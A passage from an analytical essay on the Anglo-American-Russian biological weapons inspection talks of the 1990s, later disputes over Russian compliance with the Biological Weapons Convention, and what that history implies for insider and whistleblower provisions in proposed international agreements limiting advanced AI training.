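The return visits took place in February and March 1994. Russia chose four sites: Pfizer's pharmaceutical sites at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut; the US Department of Agriculture's animal disease center on Plum Island, New York; and Evans Medical in Liverpool. Russia therefore made four visits to the two Western countries combined, the same number they had made to Russia. Three of the four Western sites belonged to private companies, while all the Russian sites belonged to the state.

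Vigo had in fact been a weapons plant. By the end of the Second World War, the United States had built facilities there to grow anthrax on a large scale and fill weapons with it. Kelly says that what remained clearly dated from the 1940s and was dilapidated. He thought it unfortunate that the Americans had never demolished it, which they had not done because of the cost.

The Russians went to Groton the following week. Kelly records no specific concern about the site and no finding of a violation. The nearest thing to a stated concern came the next year, when Russian diplomats charged that American drug factories gave the government a standby capacity to make biological weapons. Kelly also records no specific concern or finding of a violation for Plum Island, which the Russians may have chosen because it was the closest American counterpart to the veterinary institute at Pokrov.

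Russia said it was concerned that Evans Medical made anthrax. The company had actually packaged anthrax vaccine, which another agency made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War of 1990–91, and had stopped by the time the Russians came. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped the company prepare. Kelly writes that it dealt comfortably with the Russian requests for access and showed that it had never done banned work there. Kelly was a British official assessing a British site, but he was present for the visit.

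### Pfizer's resistance

Pfizer did not want the Russians in its plants at Vigo and Groton because it worried about its commercial secrets, and according to Kelly it agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. Pfizer had no part in the Joint Statement, in which the American government had promised access to property it did not own.

The Pfizer visits came with 48 hours' notice, twice what the rules required. Kelly still thought they were closer to true no-notice inspections than the visits to Russia were, because a private company had no reason to expect inspectors. He found the visits "challenging and uncomfortable" but unlikely to harm Pfizer's business.

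Gore's involvement made the dispute much more prominent and alarmed the rest of the American drug industry, which later helped turn Washington against an inspection protocol for the BWC. The contrast with Liverpool suggests that some of the damage was avoidable. But Evans had worked for the British government on the product in question, so it may have been easier to persuade.

### Russia's account

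Russian officials disagreed about the history of their own program. In a September 1992 interview quoted by Leitenberg, Anatoly Kuntsevich, who chaired Yeltsin's disarmament committee, said that "clear violations" had occurred, that remnants of the offensive program had survived into 1991, and that Russia "absolutely stopped this work" in 1992. He also said that Russia had no stockpiles to destroy because biological weapons deteriorate in storage. That was hard to reconcile with his own confidential report to Yeltsin, which had described bombs and warheads. The General Staff's directorate for chemical and biological defense claimed that year that all work on biological weapons had stopped in 1975 and that charges to the contrary were lies.

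After the visits, Russia made countercharges. On 5 April 1994 the newspaper *Izvestiya* accused Pfizer of producing biological weapons. Radio Moscow repeated the claim a week later, saying the company had kept its old weapons equipment and was now modernizing it. Leitenberg calls these charges mirror images of what the Americans and British were saying about the Russian laboratories. Kelly's description of Vigo contradicts them. In 1995 Russian diplomats were still accusing American drug companies of providing standby capacity, and gave this as their reason for holding up access to the military sites.

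Russian negotiators had a more reasonable argument about procedure. According to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM, they claimed that the Americans and British had made false accusations because earlier visits had taken place without agreed rules and definitions. The Russians therefore wanted to settle every rule and definition before anyone visited a military site.

The Russian side had a point about the definitions, but clearer rules would not have changed what the visitors saw at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. Western officials also had other grounds for their accusations, including the testimony of several defectors and Russia's own admissions. Most of the Russian statements are available in English through Leitenberg, a severe critic of the Russian side, and a fuller Russian account might make a better case.

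### London, April 1994

The three governments met in London from 26 to 28 April 1994 to review the visits and discuss next steps. The atmosphere can't have been good, because the Russian press had recently accused Pfizer, American officials had recently said that the Russian program was still running, and Yeltsin had dismissed Kuntsevich on 7 April, partly for unrelated reasons. That month Russia had sent the United Nations its annual declaration under the BWC, which added nothing to its 1992 account of the old program.

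Russia's silence about its past work was one obstacle in London. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their former offensive programs, as the Joint Statement had envisaged, but Kelly reports that the Russians did not give one in return.

The other obstacle was a set of proposed procedures for future visits, called the "Rules of the Road". They limited each visit to two days and to part of a location, and required both sides to agree on its objectives. The last condition was the most restrictive, because a host could block a visit by refusing to agree to its purpose. Kelly took the rules as the first indicator of how far the Russians were willing to cooperate. The agenda also included access to military sites, but the parties reached no agreement on it in London.

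### Moscow, October 1994

The delegations met again in Moscow on 11 and 12 October. This time the Russians gave a presentation on their offensive program, but it fell well short of what the Americans and British expected. Kelly says it made them doubt how openly and urgently the Russian government was treating the matter.

The agenda still included the Rules of the Road and commercial secrets, but it had grown to cover the funding of Biopreparat's projects, the timing and number of visits, the definition of a military facility, and access to biological laboratories that the three states ran abroad. Russian officials could use the last two items to delay any visit to Kirov, Zagorsk or Sverdlovsk.

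In an interview for the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), David Franz, an American army colonel and scientist, recalled haggling during the negotiations over how many laboratories each side could visit, how many inspectors could come, and what a host could cover up. The lead American negotiator sent him and a Russian colonel to another room to work on a disputed passage because it was "only science". He said they settled it in about twenty minutes and returned to find the others still arguing about the shape of the table and who would have the sun in their eyes.

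Franz thought the Americans and British had tried to force the Russians to confess when they should have worked with them on a common problem, and that more scientists in the delegations would have helped both sides. Most of his colleagues would have disputed this. His account shows that Russian and American officers could agree on technical language, but not that they could have agreed on opening a military institute, which was up to the Russian generals.

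### From a promise to an unanswered letter

The Russians came closest to opening the military sites at a summit in May 1995, when they agreed in principle to visits that August, according to Leitenberg. The visits had still not happened a year later.

The senior diplomats of the three countries talked again on 15 October 1995, when an anniversary event brought them to London. The only result was that biological warfare sites active before 1975 were added to the list of unresolved issues. The BWC was not yet in force when those sites were active, so work there had not violated it and had little bearing on whether Russia was complying. Kelly does not say who raised the subject. It would have suited the Russians, who had already tried to present old American equipment as a hidden reserve.

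Kelly calls access to sites outside the three countries an "insurmountable" problem. His example is the other former Soviet republics, which had inherited parts of the program but had not taken part in the talks. Leitenberg's slides for CISSM describe a Russian demand to visit the US Army's and Navy's overseas medical research units. Both may be describing the same dispute, but Kelly's example suggests that the three governments lacked the authority to open the sites, while Leitenberg treats the demand as a tactic the Russian military used to end the talks.

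No further meetings followed. In April 1996 Yevgeny Primakov, the Russian foreign minister, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not reply. Kelly calls the letter the last act of the process but does not say what was in it. The Americans may have missed a real offer, or they may have seen no point in answering a repeat of the old demands.

In the same month, a Defense Department report warned that Russia might be keeping the ability to produce biological agents. *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship*, written before the autumn of 1996, described Washington and London as frustrated that more than three years of trilateral talks had not resolved the issue.

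### Why the talks failed

The Russian military's refusal to open its institutes probably explains most of the failure. Kelly lists it among the main causes, along with Russia's refusal to give a full account of the program. It also best fits the sequence of events, especially Russia's failure to allow the visits it had promised for August 1995. Leitenberg writes in his slides for CISSM that by 1994 the Defense Ministry and the military-industrial officials were reversing whatever the Foreign Ministry's negotiators had conceded. Yazov had similarly overruled Foreign Ministry officials in January 1990.

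It is less clear why the military refused. In the mid-1990s Leitenberg interviewed half a dozen American, British and Russian officials who had taken part in the process. Some thought the Russians had obviously tried to keep the program. One American official blamed inertia, saying "it was easier for them to keep going than to change". Generals who had halted the work could also have refused, either to hide what they had done before 1992 or to protect secrets about lawful defensive work, so the refusal is weak evidence that weapons work continued.

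Reciprocity made things worse but cannot explain why the military sites stayed closed. The Americans had let Soviet officers into Fort Detrick, Dugway and Pine Bluff in December 1991, so equal treatment would already have required Moscow to open three military sites to them. Kelly argued that reciprocity drew attention away from Russia, allowed Russian officials to make counter-allegations, and was the first thing to damage Western confidence in the process. He thought tougher bargaining in 1990 might have avoided it, but conceded that it kept the process going and probably helped persuade Soviet directors to open secret laboratories to foreigners.

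Managed access, the host's right to restrict what visitors could see, limited what the teams could learn from Biopreparat. Kelly says that it essentially failed in Russia because it needs a very cooperative host, and that hosts who abused it created new suspicions. However, the talks broke down over places the Russians would not let visitors enter under any rules.

Yeltsin had the formal authority to overrule his generals. Clinton raised the matter with him in January and September 1994, and the American defense secretary, William Perry, raised it in Moscow that March. A joint commission led by Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, made no progress either. In his testimony to Congress, Leitenberg called Yeltsin "unconcerned and essentially oblivious" and said the president had washed his hands of the issue.

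Leitenberg's own slides for CISSM also contain evidence for a kinder reading. Yeltsin complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he could not find out what was happening. James Goodby, an American ambassador, compared him to the Wizard of Oz and said that he "didn't run his own government". The delays in destroying Russia's chemical weapons support this view. Kuntsevich and another general, Stanislav Petrov, also opposed that effort, and parliament provided no money for it until 2001. Russia had openly admitted having these weapons, so officials could evidently obstruct disarmament with little trouble even when they had no secret to protect.

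The generals also faced few consequences for refusing. Kelly thought the hardest task was keeping political leaders interested, because by the mid-1990s the biological issue was competing with other Russian problems that were easier to solve. The Americans did have a way to apply pressure. According to Leitenberg, Congress had made aid for destroying strategic weapons conditional on the president certifying that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements. But withholding that aid would have slowed the destruction of nuclear weapons, so Washington had good reason not to do it.

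The design of the process was partly to blame. Kelly decided in hindsight that it had been too ambitious. The parts that would have benefited Russia, such as technical cooperation and help converting its weapons facilities, never started, which left the Russians with inspections and demands for a confession. A better bargain might have strengthened the officials who wanted to cooperate, but it would probably have offered little to those who wanted to keep their institutes closed and whose president would not make them open up.

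### Kelly's lessons and his two verdicts

Kelly stressed above all that inspectors need a full account of the past program, preferably in writing. Without one, the teams in Russia had to judge what they saw against intelligence, especially what defectors had told them. Relying on this intelligence made the visits possible, but it meant that the two sides never worked from the same facts. Franz thought that demanding admissions had poisoned the relationship. Kelly would answer that a team cannot confirm that a program has ended without knowing what it consisted of.

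Kelly also wanted inspectors to have specific technical goals that they could observe and carry out on site. He admitted that such goals are hard to set when the host has disclosed so little. Key inspectors from all three countries, Kelly among them, later found the practical experience useful when working for the UN commission that investigated Iraq's weapons in the 1990s.

Kelly writes at the start of his chapter that the Trilateral Agreement "failed dramatically", but later calls it "a significant achievement" because he is judging it on a different question. The governments set up the process to establish whether Russia had stopped its biological weapons work, and it failed to do that. The teams never saw the military institutes, and the Russians never gave a full account. The visits to Biopreparat could not make up for either, since Kelly considered Biopreparat peripheral to the military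 program.

The process did much better at establishing whether the Soviet Union had cheated. The visits supported what Pasechnik had said about the sites the teams saw, and provided physical evidence of violations between 1975 and 1991. Kelly admits that they did not produce a "smoking gun", but they gave Western governments evidence beyond the word of defectors. The reports remain secret, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

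Some of Kelly's other claims for the process are weaker. He credits it with encouraging Yeltsin to admit the violations in 1992, but Yeltsin had already admitted them privately that January, months before the Joint Statement. The claim makes sense only if the process includes the pressure and visits of 1990 and 1991. Kelly also says the process influenced Yeltsin's decision to drop a Soviet reservation to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had preserved the right to answer a biological attack with biological weapons. Dropping the reservation changed Russia's legal position but did not help anyone check what was happening in its laboratories.

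Kelly thought it "remotely possible" that Russia had ended its program. If so, the Russian military had ruined the country's best opportunity to prove it.

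## Russian compliance and biological verification after 1996

After the trilateral process lapsed in 1996, foreigners gained access to Russia's former weapons laboratories mostly by funding work there. This funding made it much more credible that the old Biopreparat institutes had turned to civilian research, but it did not give foreigners access to the military institutes. The United States and Russia now accuse each other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors.

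### Access through aid

The main American aid program was Cooperative Threat Reduction, often called Nunn-Lugar after the senators who sponsored the law behind it. Most of its money went to nuclear security, but it took on biological projects in 1997. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* puts biological spending in the former Soviet republics at almost $800 million by 2009, of which only about $100 million went to Russia. The United States and Russia could not agree on terms for direct projects, so the money passed through the International Science and Technology Center, which employed former weapons scientists on peaceful research.

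The program was meant to keep scientists and pathogens from leaving, and verifying Russian compliance was at most a side benefit. The worry about scientists was reasonable. In a 2004 study, about a fifth of 602 Russian scientists surveyed had considered working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Far fewer seem to have gone. The Pentagon estimated in 1999 that about 300 Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, and it was unclear how many of them had useful knowledge of weapons.

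From 1998 the Pentagon also paid for better security at Koltsovo and Obolensk, which held two of Russia's largest collections of dangerous germs. According to NTI, American government auditors found in 2004 that a lack of Russian cooperation had hindered the Pentagon's access to other former weapons facilities. Leitenberg, writing ten years later about all the aid programs together, was reassured by what foreigners had seen through them. The two judgments are probably compatible, since the auditors were looking at one department's security projects.

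The most striking physical find came from outside Russia and, as at Stepnogorsk, from governments that had no reason to keep Moscow's secrets. In 1988 the Soviet military had secretly buried large caches of badly sterilized anthrax on its test island, Vozrozhdeniye, in case foreign inspectors came. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan inherited the island, and in the summer of 2002 crews dug up and decontaminated the caches with American help. The caches were better evidence of a past violation than the fermenters and test chambers seen during the site visits, because vaccine research could explain that equipment but not large stocks of buried anthrax.

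### What a paying guest can see

People who run an aid project visit an institute repeatedly. Over several years they can learn whether its staff publish their work, where its money comes from, and whether a floor that was closed last spring is still closed. Scientists whose salaries depend on the project have a reason to talk to them. Soviet hosts in 1991 could prepare a building for a two-day tour, but it would be much harder to pass off an institute as civilian for five years in front of people who work in it.

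But aid workers go only where the host invites them. They have no right to take samples or demand an explanation, and they may avoid rude questions to protect their projects. The institutes most willing to take foreign money are also likely to be those with the least left to hide, so good behavior at Koltsovo is weak evidence of good behavior at Kirov.

An inspector sees less of a site's ordinary life than an aid visitor does, but can ask the host about a specific suspicion and expect an answer. If the host refuses, the refusal is recorded as a failure to meet an obligation. There is no such record when an aid visit falls through. Senator Richard Lugar traveled to the military institute at Kirov after receiving signals that he might get in, but his hosts turned him away at the last minute without breaking any agreement.

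Access gained through aid also lasts only as long as the host country wants the money. In 2011 Russia announced that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center in 2015. In October 2012 it said it would not renew the American aid program, partly because it could now pay for such work itself. The two governments signed a new framework in June 2013, but the Pentagon still said in its 2014 budget that Moscow's reluctance to cooperate limited biological work in Russia.

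### The closed institutes and Sergiev Posad

The three main military institutes, at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (the former Sverdlovsk) and Sergiev Posad (the former Zagorsk), have stayed closed to foreigners. NTI adds a fourth, the military medicine institute in St. Petersburg. It also reports that generals who held senior posts in the Soviet program later directed these institutes as part of Russia's biological defense.

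At least some of the work at the military laboratories is plausibly defensive. In October 2014, Russian officials announced that the laboratories had developed experimental Ebola vaccines. Such work requires dangerous viruses and strict containment, as weapons work would.

In October 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that satellite images showed a major expansion at Sergiev Posad since 2022, with about ten new buildings. Several had rooftop ventilation equipment and other features typical of laboratories for the deadliest germs. Satellite images can show when work began, how large the buildings are, how well guarded the site is, and roughly what sort of laboratory the army is building, but not which germs are inside or what the army wants them for.

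Photographs taken from above can reveal some treaty violations. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty on missile defenses. The violation consisted of where the radar stood and which way it faced, so photographs came close to proving it. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a survey of American findings from 1984 to 2020, recounts that the United States refused to conclude further strategic arms agreements until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. Photographs are weaker evidence of a BWC violation, because the treaty does not restrict a laboratory's shape or position. In 1990 the CIA could at least compare its images with Pasechnik's account, but no public witness has yet described the new buildings at Sergiev Posad from the inside.

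### How the American finding has changed

The State Department's annual compliance reports have covered Soviet and later Russian biological work since the 1980s, but their wording has shifted back and forth. NTI quotes the 2005, 2010 and 2013 editions.

| Edition | Wording on Russia |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Some research "has legitimate biodefense applicability, but also could be used to further an offensive program" |
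| 2010 | "No indications" that dual-use research had a banned purpose |
| 2013 | "Unclear" that dual-use research had a banned purpose |
| 2021 | Russia "maintains an offensive BW program" |

In the 2005 edition, the department also raised the concern that Russian facilities were keeping the ability to switch to weapons production in a crisis. The 2010 wording was the mildest of the four. In 2013 the department withdrew the reassurance but made no accusation. In 2021, however, it concluded that Russia was violating Article I, the basic ban, and Article II, which requires members to destroy old weapons or convert them to peaceful use. It repeated this finding in 2024.

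According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, the US State Department's 2018 report discussed only Russia under the BWC, and the 2019 report added several other countries. The US State Department (2025) listed Russia alongside China, North Korea and Iran. The Washington Times (2025), summarizing that edition, wrote that Russia, North Korea and Iran were doing research that raised concerns about their adherence to the treaty. This is milder than the 2021 finding, but it is a newspaper's paraphrase and poor evidence that the US government had softened its position.

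The April 2025 edition appears to be the latest one publicly available. The law requires a new report by 15 April each year, according to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, but no 2026 edition seems to have come out by October.

The published evidence for the finding is limited, and much of it concerns what Russia has failed to disclose. Russia's 1992 declaration to the other treaty members left out Biopreparat, the Sverdlovsk outbreak and the genetic engineering of germs, and the State Department wrote in 2013 that the declarations since then had not shown what became of the old program. Most of the remaining evidence concerns the closed institutes and the ambiguous research. In August 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the army's biological institutes in Kirov, Sergiev Posad and Yekaterinburg because it associated them with a Russian weapons program, but it did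 not publish its evidence either.

Russian leaders have sometimes added to the suspicion. In a 2012 newspaper article Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, listed future weapons based on "genetic principles" among several exotic types. He did not say that Russia would build them, but that March the defense minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, confirmed that his ministry had a plan for carrying out the task. Some scholars think such weapons would violate the BWC, but the remarks are too vague to establish that anyone was making them.

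The American finding could still be right. The intelligence agencies must agree to the report, and they may have good evidence that they cannot publish without exposing a source. They were also right about the Soviet program years before they could prove it. But the American government was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, so people who have not seen the classified material can't rely on its confidence alone. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists criticized the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. That critique mainly concerned nuclear treaties, but the complaint applies at least as well to the biological finding.

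Russia denies all of it. Its government maintains that it has no stockpile of biological weapons and does no illegal development or production.

### Russia's charges over Ukraine

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has made the countercharge that laboratories there were developing components of biological weapons with American money. Ukraine and the United States deny this. The laboratories do exist and did receive American money, much of it through the same threat reduction program that had paid for locks and research at Koltsovo and Obolensk.

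Russia tried both of the treaty's complaint procedures that year. It first called a formal consultative meeting under Article V, held in Geneva in August and September. The Americans and Ukrainians answered the charges and described the laboratories as public health and veterinary facilities. The meeting ended without consensus. In October Russia took the case to the Security Council under Article VI, which no government had used before, and proposed a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained.

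Russia, the first government to use the procedure, was the successor to the Soviet Union, whose veto had made it useless in the 1980s. The vote meant that too few members thought Russia's charges worth investigating, but it did not establish that they were false. The Russian newspaper Kommersant recalled in *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* that the United Nations had said in March 2022 that it had no information about a violation by the United States or Ukraine.

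The charges have continued. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US director of national intelligence, released material on what *Kommersant* described as about 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that studied pathogens. Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, whose branch of the Russian army also runs the closed military institutes, treated the release as confirmation. Sputnik's *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026) reported his argument that the germs in the laboratories did not match Ukraine's health problems, such as rubella, diphtheria and tuberculosis. He also cited large stocks of cholera, tularemia and brucellosis agents at an institute in Kharkov, and projects on how ticks, insects and migrating animals spread disease.

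This is a weak case for a weapons program. Health services study rare and dangerous diseases so they can recognize outbreaks, and tracking the animals that carry tularemia is ordinary public health work. The size of the Kharkov stocks could matter because what the treaty allows depends partly on quantity, but the Russian state outlet Sputnik gave no amounts. Rtishchev also complained that the American release had left out the projects he considered most clearly military, which would mean that it did not confirm them.

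His reasoning resembles some of what American officials have said about Russia. Both sides infer a purpose from dual-use research, secrecy and a list of germs. But the Western case against the Soviet Union eventually included accounts from two senior insiders and an admission by the Russian president, and Moscow has published no comparable evidence about Ukraine. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, told reporters that the Americans and Ukrainians had failed to answer Russia's questions because they could not dispute the facts. Both countries had answered in Geneva, but their answers did not satisfy Russia.

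In October 2026 Russia and 17 other states, including China and Iran, asked the UN secretary-general to review the rules for investigating alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules date from 1989, so there is a fair argument for updating them. However, they would have been little help against Biopreparat, because the Soviet violation was developing and producing weapons, and the rules cover only their use.

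### The protocol and the rejection of 2001

In 1994, while the trilateral talks were stalling, BWC members tried to add inspections to the treaty by creating the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. Under the draft's main provisions, governments would declare their dual-use activities and facilities, inspectors would make routine visits to the declared sites, and a member that suspected a violation could request an investigation at short notice.

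The protocol would have filled some of the gaps in the Joint Statement, above all by having an international body, rather than the accuser, visit sites. But it could not have solved the problem of proving what a test chamber was for.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that the draft would not improve verification of compliance, would do little to deter cheating, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The negotiations stopped, and that December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The treaty's review conference adjourned for a year.

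The business part of Mahley's argument supports Kelly's view that the Russian visits to Pfizer in 1994 helped turn Washington against the protocol. But drug companies would have worried about inspectors and trade secrets even if the Russians had never gone to Groton. Industrial opposition was not inevitable, since the American chemical industry had supported the chemical weapons treaty despite a similar threat to its secrets, and a calmer first experience with inspectors might have helped.

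Pfizer's resistance is best seen as a contributing cause, since the other reasons were probably at least as important. The Bush administration distrusted arms control treaties generally and had defensive projects it did not want foreigners to see. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several of these projects, including a CIA test of a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The claim that inspections could not catch a determined cheat also fits what had happened in Russia.

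Supporters of the protocol could instead argue from the same visits that a treaty could supply the clear definitions and neutral inspectors the trilateral process had lacked, but nobody has been able to test which side was right.

### The working group at the end of 2026

For two decades the convention's members did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022 the Ninth Review Conference ended the deadlock by creating a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven subjects. All decisions require consensus among the convention's members, who numbered 190 by 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

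The group failed to finish its report in December 2025 and continued into 2026. Richard Guthrie, an independent observer, covered its August session daily in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He noted that most delegations supported the draft's direction and that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification measures, the issue on which the protocol had failed. Russia pressed for its own proposal on military laboratories abroad, a subject it had already raised in the trilateral talks.

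By the end of the session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, as Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That included nearly all the passages on what future verification talks should cover. The figure overstates how close the group is to success, because the chair had set aside some of the hardest questions, such as when the new bodies would need consensus to act, and no paragraph binds any delegation until all delegations accept the whole report.

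The verification text is also modest. It would create another working group on verification, open to all members. The group's topics would follow Article I: banned activities, germs and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. The Dutch facilitator said, according to a United Nations transcript, that he had tried not to prescribe too much of what the experts should discuss. The text does not yet cover who could enter a military laboratory, or on what grounds.

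The working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next review conference will consider its report in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether to move the work to another forum, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol bans the use of biological weapons but not their development or production, so building Biopreparat would not have violated it.

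## Insider testimony in proposals for AI agreements

Several of the international agreements that researchers have proposed to limit advanced AI rely on insiders to reveal cheating. A government could hide banned AI work inside a legal industry, which is a version of the problem that the BWC's members have failed to solve for fifty years. The Soviet case is a useful test of relying on insiders, because an insider did expose a state that was determined to cheat, but only after about fifteen years.

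### Limits on training and research

The proposed agreements would mostly limit large training runs and research that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. In a training run, a developer uses thousands of specialized chips to build an AI model from data. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a complete draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many operations.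 A council would govern the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members.

Other proposals are less restrictive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer-reviewed, discusses rules such as requiring safety tests before a company deploys a powerful model widely. It covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

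No binding international agreement of this kind appears to exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for one. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) still had to assume that the NATO countries and China might sign. So nobody has tried these insider schemes under an AI treaty, and the Soviet case provides some of the closest available evidence of how they might work.

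### How the proposals would use insiders

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and ordinary national intelligence work.

The most detailed of the proposals is a whistleblower program. It calls for private meetings in person because encrypted messages would probably not be enough, as a state could film its staff or tamper with their computers. The verifier (a foreign government or an international body) would control a building near the workplace, and the inspected state would have to send relevant employees there regularly to talk. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the state's security service could not tell who had said something.

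Employees could also check what their employer had declared about their own projects. An official from each side would supervise, but neither could see the employee's screen. This would help when employees don't know that they are taking part in a violation. An engineer who doesn't know what the treaty allows could still notice that the declaration describes a different model from the one she worked on.

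The paper also suggests financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines their tips lead to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. To discourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues would pay only after someone had independently confirmed the claim.

Interviews would reach people who had not chosen to come forward. Employees can agree on a lie but may struggle to tell it consistently under questioning. The paper proposes limiting questions to agreed subjects so that interviewers could not use them to collect trade secrets. It advises against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

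The earlier report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes similar proposals in less detail. It proposes asylum guarantees for whistleblowers, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral locations. It rates both whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year, while many of its technical methods would need years of development. However, a program set up that quickly might still fail to identify any violators.

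Baker and colleagues are more cautious, calling the effectiveness of whistleblower programs "unclear" because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. But they also write that any one of the six layers, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. The Soviet record makes it hard to believe that the whistleblower layer could do so.

The 2025 draft treaty turns these ideas into legal obligations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where they worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. The treaty would protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, including contractors, suppliers and public officials, and their relatives and close associates. Governments could not fire, prosecute, threaten or imprison them, or stop them from traveling, and nondisclosure agreements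 could not bar them from reporting violations. Punishing an informant would violate the treaty. Members would also have to offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for the asylum provision. Section 7 of the CIA Act of 1949 allowed the United States to admit up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, in the interest of national security or intelligence. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states, and specifically included experts in biological weapons.

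These laws show that a government can quickly create a way to admit people with sensitive knowledge, but they are limited precedents for the draft. Both let the United States admit people it wanted, while the draft would oblige many governments to take in informants, including some whose evidence might embarrass an ally. Scher and colleagues recognize that the 1951 Refugee Convention might need a supplement to cover AI informants clearly.

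A government could also use asylum to recruit a rival's best researchers. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Paperclip, which brought German rocket engineers to America after the Second World War, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. If an AI researcher fled to a rival country and took a job there, his old government would probably call it theft, no matter what he had reported.

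### How the schemes would have worked in the Soviet Union

The private visits would have helped most, because regular meetings with foreign officials might have let Pasechnik talk years earlier, without defecting. Other insiders might have used them too, such as the scientist at his old institute who whispered a warning to a visiting journalist in 1992.

The 1991 tours also provide some evidence that interviews can be useful, since staff at Koltsovo and Obolensk made revealing slips even though the visits were hurried. Interviewers would probably have learned much more by questioning such people separately for hours, but only if the hosts stayed out of the room. The draft treaty lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. Under that rule, a Biopreparat official or a KGB officer would have sat beside the witness. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to hold interviews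 in a neutral location with guarantees of privacy is much better.

Verifiers must first know whom to invite. The Soviet declaration of 1987 left out Biopreparat, so its employees would not have been on any list. Baker and colleagues suggest checking staff lists against publications and social media, and testing whether people know what their supposed jobs require. They add that anyone sent as an impostor could report the deception. These checks could work well for a known AI company but would be much less useful for a project whose existence the verifier did not suspect.

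The ban on retaliation would depend on the good faith of the government the informant was accusing. A state secretly breaking the main rule of a treaty would have little reason to obey its rules on whistleblowers. Asylum is more dependable because another government provides it, but it only helps people who can leave the country.

The draft's rules for handling reports also have a serious flaw. They require the agreement's technical body to protect informants' identities, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A report on a secret Chinese project would therefore go to Beijing. Even with the informant's name removed, details known to only ten people could identify the source. The written "expressions of concern" under the Joint Statement created a similar risk for defectors.

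The draft's procedure for acting on a report has the same weakness as the BWC's. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the governing council had approved the inspection by consensus. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could presumably block an inspection of its own sites, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed an inquiry in the Security Council. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop them.

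Baker and colleagues propose more useful responses to uncertain evidence. A verifier could ask for clarification, then focus on the suspect organization, then demand more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, it could ask the state to switch off some of its chips during the investigation. The Joint Statement had no comparable steps, so visits that raised suspicions led mostly to more talks. A government could still refuse any of these requests. Finke assumes that signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but Moscow was willing to risk its reputation for years.

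### How often might an insider come forward?

The Soviet case allows a very rough calculation. Biopreparat produced one senior source in about 15 years, from its founding to Pasechnik's defection. If it had about 30,000 staff, that is one source in 450,000 person-years, or about 2 per million person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have roughly a 0.1 percent chance of producing a source in a given year.

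That figure is misleadingly low, because most of Biopreparat's staff either did not know its purpose or could not leave the country. If only 300 people knew the purpose and had some chance to leave, the rate is one source per 300 × 15 = 4,500 person-years. The figure of 300 is an assumption, though not an absurd one for an organization with 150 managers at its headquarters.

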